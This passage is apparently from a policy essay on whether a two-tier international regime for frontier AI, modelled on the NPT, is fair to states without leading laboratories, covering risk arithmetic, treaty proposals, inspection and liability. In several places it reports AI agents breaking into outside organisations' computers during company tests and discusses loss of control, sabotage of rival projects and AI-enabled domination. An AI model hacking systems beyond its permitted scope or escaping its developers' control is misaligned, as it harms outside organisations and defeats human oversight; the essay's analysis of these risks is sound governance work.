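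Nobody can measure how likely such a catastrophe is, because none has happened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions, and most respondents put the chance below 10%.

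Much lower figures could also justify precautions. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. An estimated one-in-a-thousand risk of an AI catastrophe is more than 300 times that limit.

The first premise is therefore plausible enough to act on, but it applies to the leaders too. A 10% risk of catastrophe from a laboratory in California should worry Kenyans as much as the same risk from one in Nairobi.

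### The arithmetic of fewer developers

Suppose n developers work independently and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year. Each avoids one with probability 1-p, and all of them do with probability (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one accident is 1-(1-p)^n.

| Developers | Yearly risk from each | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | about 18% |
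| 5 | 1% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 2% |
| 2 | 3% | about 6% |

These inputs are invented, since nobody knows the real value of p. If p stays at 1% per developer, going from twenty developers to two removes almost nine-tenths of the total risk. But if the remaining two race each other and their risk rises to 3% each, their combined risk is higher than that of five developers at 1% each.

The chance of an accident depends as much on how long developers operate as on how many there are. If each developer runs a 1% risk every year, two developers over ten years have the same 18% chance of an accident as twenty developers in one year. Licensing only two developers therefore mostly delays the risk, and somebody has to use that time to make the technology safer.

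The formula also assumes that all developers are equally dangerous, which is unlikely if stronger models are harder to control. Suppose instead that two leaders each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and eighteen weaker developers each have a 0.1% chance. The total risk is about 7.6%. Barring the eighteen would exclude 90% of developers but lower the risk only to 5.9%. The case for tiers is stronger if the newcomers would soon catch up and be more careless than the leaders.

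Racing also breaks the assumption that developers' risks are independent, because each developer's risk then depends on what the others do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials who fear losing to a rival will tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and safety spending can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. If that is right, two equal rivals could be a bad pair to license.

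Other connections between developers make their number matter less to the risk. If all of them use the same methods and would fail from the same flaw, twenty may be hardly more dangerous than one. Developers can also learn from each other's mistakes. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) criticises treating the risk of nuclear war as a series of coin flips. Nye thinks war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened the leaders on both sides. A bad but survivable AI accident might similarly make every laboratory more careful.

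Developers who are barred may carry on with smuggled chips. Gomes expects more of them to stay visible to auditors if they have subsidised access to a monitored cloud. Without that alternative, a licensing scheme might lead some developers to hide their work instead of stopping.

### More developers or more judges?

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another way that having more actors increases risk, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Several well-intentioned people must each decide whether to do something that will affect everybody, and any one of them can do it alone. Each makes some error in judging the consequences. The most over-optimistic person goes ahead, even if all the others hold back.

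Suppose that each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. This is a good reason to worry about having many developers even if all of them are responsible, so the argument doesn't depend on calling poorer states reckless.

But the three philosophers proposed that each person defer to the group, for instance by going ahead only if a majority would approve, rather than simply that fewer people be involved. If five laboratories vote and a release needs three votes, the chance of a wrong release falls below 1%. More voters would lower it further, as long as their mistakes are independent. The curse therefore supports having fewer states act alone and more states judge whether anyone should act. A regime that gives two powers the right both to build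 and to decide reduces the number of states acting alone but does not bring more states into the decision.

### Cannot stop, or will not?

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models the same day. The order covered the use of models, not their training, but a government with this much power over a company could presumably stop its training runs too. The third premise must therefore mean that other countries cannot force the United States or China to stop.

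Hendrycks and colleagues doubt even this. They expect each power to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner dominance or to escape control, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start by spying on the project and could then secretly corrupt its training. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, or use missiles as a last resort. A government that expected this would have little reason to start such a project. Burying the data centre would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

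*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but finds it implausible that deterrence would stop progress for good. It also warns of military escalation. If projects became well protected against hacking, rivals could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, and a mistake about a rival's intentions could start a war. Deterrence would also give no influence to most have-nots, such as Malawi, because they cannot credibly threaten a data centre in Texas.

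The leaders could also agree to stop. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admit that the political will does not exist yet. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but left everyone else free, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, neither leader has much reason to stop alone, and a halt by both would need other countries to join.

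The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will go home only if the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument may give the parents a good reason to pay, but the kidnapper cannot use it to justify himself, because he is the one keeping the child from going home.

The third premise has the same weakness when the leading states use it. A Kenyan minister can sensibly tell parliament that the great powers will not stop and that Kenya is still safer if its neighbours sign. But an American or Chinese official who says "we cannot be stopped" is describing a decision that his own government is making. Each government can answer that the other would carry on, which may excuse refusing to stop alone but not refusing to discuss stopping together. Trivedi asked for the same consistency in 1967, when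 he said that realism should apply to all states.

### What could a have-not reasonably reject?

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare the person's burden under that principle with the burdens others would bear under the alternatives. Scanlon was writing about individuals, but the test is useful for states if we remember that the burdens fall on their people.

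By this test, inequality alone is not enough reason to reject a two-tier regime. In the first example above, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 18% in an unrestricted world with twenty developers and 2% in a world with two. A have-not state that insisted on the unrestricted world would ask everyone, including its own citizens, to accept nine times the risk for the sake of equal rights.

A have-not state has a much stronger objection if the leaders could stop developing frontier AI too. The leaders would lose profits and perhaps a military advantage by stopping. If they continue, the have-nots bear part of the risk of a catastrophe and also give up the chance to build the technology themselves. A leader cannot reasonably expect them to accept both burdens so that it can keep its advantage.

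Defenders of tiers may reply that a ban on everyone would collapse, leaving the world with all twenty developers. On the same invented figures, if a ban removes all risk while it holds, it is safer than two licensed developers at 1% each unless the chance that it is no longer in force in a given year is above about 11%. If racing has pushed the licensed pair to 3% each, that threshold rises to about 32%. Real bans would leave some risk from secret projects, which could be especially dangerous because nobody would be checking them. But a two-tier regime can collapse too, and resentment gives the states in its lower tier an extra reason to leave.

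Nye, who was in charge of nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, accepts that nine states will keep nuclear weapons for now, since he thinks they are unlikely to disarm soon. He accepts this on the condition that they keep the weapons only for self-defence, never treat them as normal weapons, and minimise harm to innocent people. They should also reduce the near-term risk of nuclear war and try to rely less on the weapons over time. He does not ask for zero risk, because he thinks that some is unavoidable and that unilateral disarmament could encourage aggressors.

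Leading AI developers would have trouble meeting similar conditions. They sell many of their strongest models as ordinary commercial products, and their governments want to rely on AI more each year. Nye's conditions also concern the owners' behavior and do not require the consent of the states without weapons. A licensed laboratory could therefore meet all five without giving the have-nots any say.

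Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, objects that Nye's conditions rest on flawed assumptions about nuclear weapons and the inherent risks of deterrence. A similar objection applies to AI. Requiring licensed developers to be careful helps only if careful developers can control what they build, and under the first premise they might not be able to.

### Proposals that bind the leaders, and proposals that don't

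The plan called "Chips for Peace" openly has tiers, since its members could keep developing frontier AI while restricting supplies to outsiders.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips from a narrow group of "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and "small pariah states". But they also recommend that only "responsible states" hold the weights of models that people could turn into weapons, and they give no test of responsibility, so Brazil or Indonesia could not tell whether it qualified. They reject a voluntary moratorium because it could not be verified, and an American monopoly because it would invite attack. In the long run, they hope that superintelligence will be developed slowly under the supervision of several states, with its benefits shared by negotiation.

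Other writers propose limits that would apply to everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft borrows from both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want one cap for the whole world. They would test models' capabilities to decide when better algorithms require a lower cap.

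The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of these bans. It prohibits every party from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a limit that some of the leading models of 2025 exceeded. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need permission, and smaller runs do not. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. People can still use existing models, but cannot use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. The leaders would therefore keep the models they have and stop building stronger ones, which is close to the freeze on nuclear weapons that India asked for in 1967.

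The training rule applies equally to everyone, but the United States and China have more power to run the agreement. They are at first the only members of the executive council, which sets policy and can admit others. Each council member can veto the decisions of the technical body that revises the limits. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run in the middle band in person, after the developer has reported all its code and data. India's own language models use roughly 10^23 operations, so an Indian laboratory would need a Chinese inspector's written approval to train one, which an Indian government seems very unlikely to accept.

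Scher and his co-authors reply that the council reflects where the power over AI lies, and that a small council can act quickly. The leaders would also give up the most; Scher and his co-authors accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement. These are good reasons to give the two powers a large role at the start, but they don't explain why India should have no inspectors of its own at an American data centre.

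A state that stayed out would have neither equal rights nor the freedom to develop frontier AI. The members would deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them, and they could escalate from sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project by unspecified means. The authors defend this by arguing that the NPT survived India, Pakistan and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas a single superintelligence built outside their agreement could be as bad as a large nuclear war. If they are right about the danger, an agreement that binds only volunteers is not enough, but that would not make an attack on a non-member lawful.

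Gomes proposed a newer alternative in 2026, safeguards that would limit large jobs on chips whose workloads cannot be verified. An international body with a role like the IAEA's would supervise the system. The same safeguards could apply in Brasília and San Francisco, though they would not by themselves stop the leaders from training more powerful models.

| Proposal | Does it stop the leaders from training stronger models? | Position of other states |
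|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | No, but they regulate their own developers | Join, or lose supplies |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only if they fear sabotage | Unclear, depending on who counts as "responsible" |
| Gomes | No | Can use open models on chips with safeguards |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes, above the cap | Same cap |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, above the cap | Same cap, supervised by the United States and China |

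A symmetric ban answers the complaint about unequal law better than any licence for a few. But it needs the consent of the states with most to lose, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty. Scher and his co-authors try to avoid this problem by starting with the two leaders and offering them control. Their draft would give states without frontier AI a fair rule but little say over how it is applied. Many of those states might still prefer that to a licence that lets the leaders carry on.

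### What if the licensed few are the danger?

In 2026 leading American laboratories disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests, and some paused part of their work to improve their safeguards. The companies most likely to get a licence had therefore not always been able to contain their own systems. Their models are among the most capable in the world, so losing control of one could do more damage than a similar failure at a small laboratory.

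Supporters of licensing can reply that smaller developers might be no better. A company with few security staff may not notice what its agents are doing, and one that reports no incidents may not be looking for them. Inspectors could also watch two companies more closely than twenty. These replies support keeping the number of developers low, but not exempting the remaining ones from limits, since the incidents happened at companies with more money and expertise than almost any newcomer would have.

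The incidents make it harder to assume that the licensed developers will be the safe ones, although they were not catastrophes and we cannot work out p from them. If most of the risk comes from the strongest developers, as in the example with eighteen weaker developers, a regime that restricts only the weaker ones gives up a lot of fairness for a small gain in safety.

### Exclusive rights as a route to domination

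Even if the leaders kept control of their AI systems, they might use those systems to control everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. They also fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. Scher and colleagues think the power could end up with one to ten people at a private company.

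Ford would presumably reply that subjection is better than extinction. That is true, but a permanent world dictatorship is also one of the catastrophes an AI regime should prevent. Anyone who argues from catastrophe therefore has to count the danger a licence creates as well as the danger it removes.

A ban on stronger models largely avoids this problem, because the leaders would not get the decisive advantage. A smaller version of the problem remains, because somebody would have to track chips, watch researchers and inspect data centres. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal limits, transparency and control by several states. Control by several states would be a weak safeguard if the council never grew beyond its first two members.

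Another reply is to license rivals, so that each can stop the other from dominating the world. This might protect the United States and China from each other, but it offers less protection to everyone else. During the Cold War, the two superpowers deterred each other from a direct attack, but both still sent troops into smaller countries.

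## What would the leading states have to accept in return?

A country that gave up frontier AI would depend on how the leading states behaved afterwards. It would want promises whose fulfilment it could check, with consequences if the leading states broke them. States without nuclear weapons have asked for such promises since the 1960s, so the gaps in the NPT are a good guide to what an AI treaty would need. Most of the duties below would fill those gaps. Liability is an additional duty, included because AI systems have already broken into computers in other countries.

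| Duty on the leaders | What the NPT has | How others could check | What a breach would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated limits on their own training and releases | A promise to negotiate | Chip registers, power use, training logs | The run stops and inspectors lock up the model |
| The same inspections as everyone else | Voluntary offers that leave out military sites | Inspectors from both tiers | A refusal counts as exceeding the limit |
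| No use of AI to attack or coerce states that abstain | Separate declarations, mostly with exceptions | Usage logs, opened after an attack | Members help the victim and cut supplies to the attacker |
| A vote for the have-nots on thresholds | A veto for each nuclear-weapon state | Published votes and reasons | The change does not bind states denied a vote |
| Payment for harm abroad | Nothing | Incident reports and a claims panel | The panel pays from money the leaders deposited |
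| Release of the have-nots if the leaders default | Withdrawal on three months' notice | A panel that must rule by a fixed date | Limits on supplies to the have-nots lapse |

### Limits with dates and numbers

Article VI sets no date, but when the parties extended the NPT in 1995, they agreed to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996 and to start talks at once on ending production of fissile material for weapons. Negotiators met the test ban deadline, but the fissile material talks had no closing date and, apart from a few weeks in 1998, have never taken place. The deadline was not the only difference, since the nuclear powers had by then done most of the testing they wanted, but with a date other states can at least see when someone has broken a promise.

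Great powers have accepted numerical limits on their own weapons before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States each agreed to keep no more than 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000. All three scrapped ships. The treaty restrained the strongest navies as well as the weaker ones, but Japan still resented its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

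An AI treaty could cap the operations in any one training run from a stated date, cap the chips each leader may add in a year, and require a fixed period of testing before release. In a two-tier regime the leaders would also accept a cap, though a higher one than everyone else's. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest checking compliance with such limits much as governments check tax compliance. Registering chips and licensing their use would prevent many violations, as withholding tax from wages does, and reviews of computing logs would find others later. They concede that some of the hardware this would need, such as chips with built-in limits, is not ready.

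A fine would be a weak penalty for breaking the cap, because the leading state would still have the model. Ordering the company to delete it would not be much better, since a copy of the weights is easy to hide. Inspectors would need to catch a forbidden training run before it finished, which means visiting often or monitoring continuously.

### The same inspections for the leaders

Like India, West Germany and Japan objected to one-sided inspections. They feared that inspectors would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets while American competitors went uninspected. On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. France, the Soviet Union and China eventually followed, and the last of the five agreements took effect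 in 1989.

Under these voluntary offers, each nuclear-weapon state lists the sites that inspectors may visit and can remove sites from the list. The IAEA has little money to spare for inspections in countries that may legally own nuclear weapons, so it inspects only a few of the listed sites.

Even India did not press for equal inspection as hard as it could have. The secret telegram *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers* (Husain 1968) records that officials agreed safeguards should be "uniformly applicable to all", but did not want the delegation to stress this so much that it embarrassed the Soviet Union, which had not offered to accept them.

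The nuclear offers spread the burden of inspection more fairly, but inspectors could not catch a nuclear-weapon state breaking a limit on its arsenal, because the NPT sets none. Inspectors in the leading AI states would have a limit to enforce, and they would find most of the relevant machines there. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures that put the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined speed of large groups of AI chips) at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%. Inspectors who visited only other countries would miss roughly nine-tenths of that performance.

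Inspection on the same terms would mean equal notice and equal access, with some inspectors coming from have-not states. Exempting military sites would do more damage than it does under the NPT, because a leading state could move a forbidden training run into an exempt data centre and sell the resulting model commercially.

### Promises not to attack or coerce

In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered help to non-nuclear states that suffered a nuclear attack, but only if they had joined the NPT. Husain's telegram shows that India wanted assurances for every state without nuclear weapons and strongly objected to limiting them to treaty members. The Security Council kept that limit in the resolution it adopted that June, and India abstained. By 1995 all five nuclear-weapon states had also declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced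 them, though only China made this promise without exceptions.

Assurances can fail completely. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to coerce it economically. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. The agreement provided for consultations and, if nuclear weapons were involved, an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

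A country attacked with AI might not know who did it. The leading states could keep records of how people use their frontier models and open those records to independent investigators after a serious attack. This might work for commercial models, but a military agency would keep its own records and could falsify them. A promise not to attack would therefore be the hardest of the six duties to verify.

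Coercion through access is easier to detect, because customers notice when a service stops. In June 2026, foreign users of Anthropic's models got no warning before they lost access. A treaty could require three months' notice before a cutoff, except in emergencies when the leading state also switches the model off for its own citizens. A government that restored its own companies' access first would then violate the treaty.

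### A vote on the thresholds

Al Ramiah and colleagues want their expert panel to act quickly, and point out that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in parliament. But somebody still has to decide how large a safety margin to leave, and a have-not state might reasonably want less caution about medical models than an American official would.

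The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a voting rule that an AI treaty could borrow. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered if two-thirds agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision then binds all of them. In an AI treaty with only two leaders, however, a majority of the leaders means both, so each would have a veto. The have-nots could accept a veto on loosening a cap, but they would have good reason to refuse one on tightening it, since either leader could then block a lower limit on its own laboratories.

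### Paying for harm abroad

Space law shows how a state can be held liable for a dangerous technology. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless and even if a private company owned it. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

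No such rule covers AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a "loss of control". Australia could also try suing over the alleged breach of its health data portal, but it has no treaty that makes the United States responsible for what an American company's agents do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him and agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. Under a fault-based rule, a Kenyan hospital would have to prove what went wrong inside a San Francisco laboratory, which it would not have to do under a rule like the one for satellites.

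That rule suits an agent that escapes during a company's own tests, but it suits open-weight models less well, because thousands of strangers may have modified them and the hospital would still have to find out which one attacked it. No fund would be large enough to cover a catastrophe either, so liability is mostly a way to make companies more careful and to pay for smaller accidents.

### Releasing the have-nots

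A state without nuclear weapons that suspended or left the NPT would alarm its own neighbours. An AI treaty could specify a consequence that takes effect automatically when a leading state fails to meet its obligations, and that is less self-defeating for the other states.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a useful mechanism, though the great powers designed it to punish a have-not. Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025 and sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that the step was valid.

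For AI, an independent panel could rule that a leading state had failed to meet a limit by its deadline. Restrictions on the have-nots would then lapse after thirty days unless the have-nots voted to keep them. Lifting the cap on training immediately would be unwise, because twenty new developers would endanger everyone if frontier AI is as dangerous as the treaty assumes. The leaders might also doubt that anyone would use a right to lift it. The have-nots could instead get freer access to chips and lighter inspections first, and a higher cap only if the leader kept missing its limits.

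Some states without a leading laboratory could apply more pressure. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory they need. A treaty could commit these states to cut off supplies to a leading state that breaks its obligations. The threat would matter more to the United States than to China, which already cannot buy the best machines. But Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American protection, so Washington might not believe they would carry out the threat.

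### What the leaders have offered so far

No leading state has promised any of this to the have-nots. The most specific offers come from American companies. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

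According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Amodei thinks international agreements could range from banning plainly dangerous uses to a general slowdown, which he considers unlikely soon because it is hard to verify. He also wrote that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. That may reassure Washington, but it gives Brazil or Kenya little reason to see the slowdown as a concession in return for their own restraint. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance.

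On 30 November, Amodei outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the law would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days and has delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

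These waiting periods are closer to a dated limit than anything in Article VI, but they are modest, because a company can keep using its previous model for research during the wait. Anthropic could also shorten its own wait at any time without breaking a promise to any state. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep the export controls on China. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

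Anthropic has gone furthest on inspection. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited cuts to protect information such as customer data and model design. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that METR may say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive. Outsiders can therefore learn something about whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, but METR cannot enforce them, and no foreign government chose METR.

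OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information from it to protect security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but researchers interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made similar complaints. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. An IAEA inspector who could speak only to people the host had approved would not reassure many governments.

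President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee these measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single way of testing.

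The White House AI accord refers to a positive future "for the American people and the world" but gives the world no right to complain (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it.

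On 3 December, the accord gained deadlines for checking the models, though not for limiting them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Trump has refused to limit them. Alberto quotes him answering the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same visit, he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This is the closest thing to an assurance about military use, and it could make a mistaken attack less likely. But the agreement does not forbid a deliberate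 attack, the two governments left it out of every written statement, and they made the promise only to each other.

American law could bind the companies more tightly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If Congress passed it, courts could enforce it against every American laboratory. Other states would benefit, but a later Congress could repeal the law without asking them.

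### Would inspection give away too much?

An inspector who reads a company's training code can remember its best ideas and take them home. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Inspectors checking compliance with a training cap would need information about compute above all. Governments have also abused inspections. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

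Openness might also weaken deterrence. A rival that learned the location and capacity of a leading state's main data centres would know what to attack, and might discover that the state was weaker than it seemed.

Inspectors can often count things without learning how they work. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during some inspections. AI inspectors could likewise count chips, measure electricity and read a sealed record of operations without seeing a model's code or weights. To revise the cap, they would also need to test models' capabilities, which they could do through an ordinary user's connection.

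Such methods would still reveal how much computing power each leader has. This might strengthen some forms of deterrence, since the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that a leading company can accept much closer scrutiny than a chip count. However, METR is an American nonprofit, and Anthropic would probably be less willing to accept the same scrutiny from Chinese officials.

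Some risk of leaks would therefore remain, for the have-nots as well as the leaders. An Indian company has trade secrets, and under a two-tier treaty it would have to admit inspectors whom its American competitors could help train. The leaders could hardly tell India that this risk is small if they consider it too great for their own laboratories.

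## Would a time limit answer the objection?

Even if the leading states accepted all these duties, a country in the lower tier might stay there forever. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it, could prevent that. A state excluded for five years has less to complain about than one permanently excluded by the NPT's 1967 cutoff. The clause should also give lower-tier states leverage, because the leading states would have a reason to keep their promises if they needed those states' votes to renew the regime.

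Three unequal arms agreements had time limits, and each ended differently.

### How the NPT lost its expiry date

The NPT took effect in 1970 for an initial term of twenty-five years. After that, a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The approaching decision did bring concessions. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, these included the five powers' declarations that they would not use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them. The Security Council took note of the declarations on 11 April 1995, six days before the conference opened. Opponents of an indefinite extension hoped to extract more concessions at every renewal, according to the Mail & Guardian. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which included most developing countries, therefore wanted to renew the treaty for 25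 years at a time.

South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, helped to defeat that plan. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) gives an account from inside the delegation. In February, officials at du Preez's ministry recommended extending the treaty for 15-year periods, each needing a new vote. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them at a meeting on 1 and 2 April. He thought the treaty too important to risk, and compared freedom from nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. South Africa would instead support an indefinite extension, along with principles that would morally bind the nuclear-weapon states. Officials drafted the principles overnight.

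Morojele (1995) reported in *A Crisis of Identity* that some critics thought South Africa had bowed to American pressure. President Clinton had written to Nelson Mandela in February. Du Preez denies that the letter changed anything, and *Birth of a norm champion* (2019) also finds that scholars have overstated the effect of American pressure. But the United States campaigned far beyond South Africa, and *A subtle call to greatness* argues that its dominance after the Cold War let it entrench a regime widely considered unjust.

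Nobody knows how a vote would have gone. Canada privately collected 103 signatures for indefinite extension from the 175 parties, while campaigners who studied the delegations' speeches counted at most 73 in favour without conditions. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a vote by joining the extension to other decisions. Acronym Institute's *Reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1998) reprints them:

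- more preparatory meetings before each five-yearly review, so that parties could check progress;
- a set of principles and objectives, which contained the test-ban deadline and the promise of fissile material talks, along with "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals;
- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Dhanapala told the delegates that a permanent treaty did not mean "the permanence of nuclear apartheid between nuclear haves and have-nots".

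The haves kept some of these promises. They met the test-ban deadline, although the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reports that non-aligned governments had feared pressure for a ban would fade after the conference. The ban has still not taken effect. In 2000, five years after the expiry date was removed, the nuclear-weapon states even gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They now have far fewer warheads than in 1995, though the cuts resulted more from the end of the Cold War and American-Russian agreements than from the conference. Flatoff and Kimball recall that the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review because of a proposed conference on the Middle East weapons-free zone.

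Thomas Graham led the American campaign to make the treaty permanent. Three years after that campaign succeeded, Graham and Shaw (1998) wrote in *Nearing a Fork in the Road* that the nuclear-weapon states should do much more to meet their disarmament duties. But the other parties could no longer press for this by refusing to renew the treaty, so Graham could only urge those states to act.

Du Preez accepts that permanence eroded their leverage, but he doubts that a 25-year renewal would have survived. The next decision would have fallen to the 2022 conference, where Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a review conference needs consensus but an extension needed only a majority, so Russia could not have stopped an extension alone.

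The have-nots' leverage was also weak for a more basic reason, because letting the treaty lapse would have ended their neighbours' restraint while the nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons. South Africa told the conference that ending the treaty was "not an acceptable option", and a state that says so can gain little by threatening to end it.

### The naval treaty that Japan outgrew

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with less for France and Italy. The treaty would end for all five parties two years after any one of them gave notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The parties also agreed to meet after eight years to consider whether new technology required changes.

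Japan had sensible reasons to accept a smaller share. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

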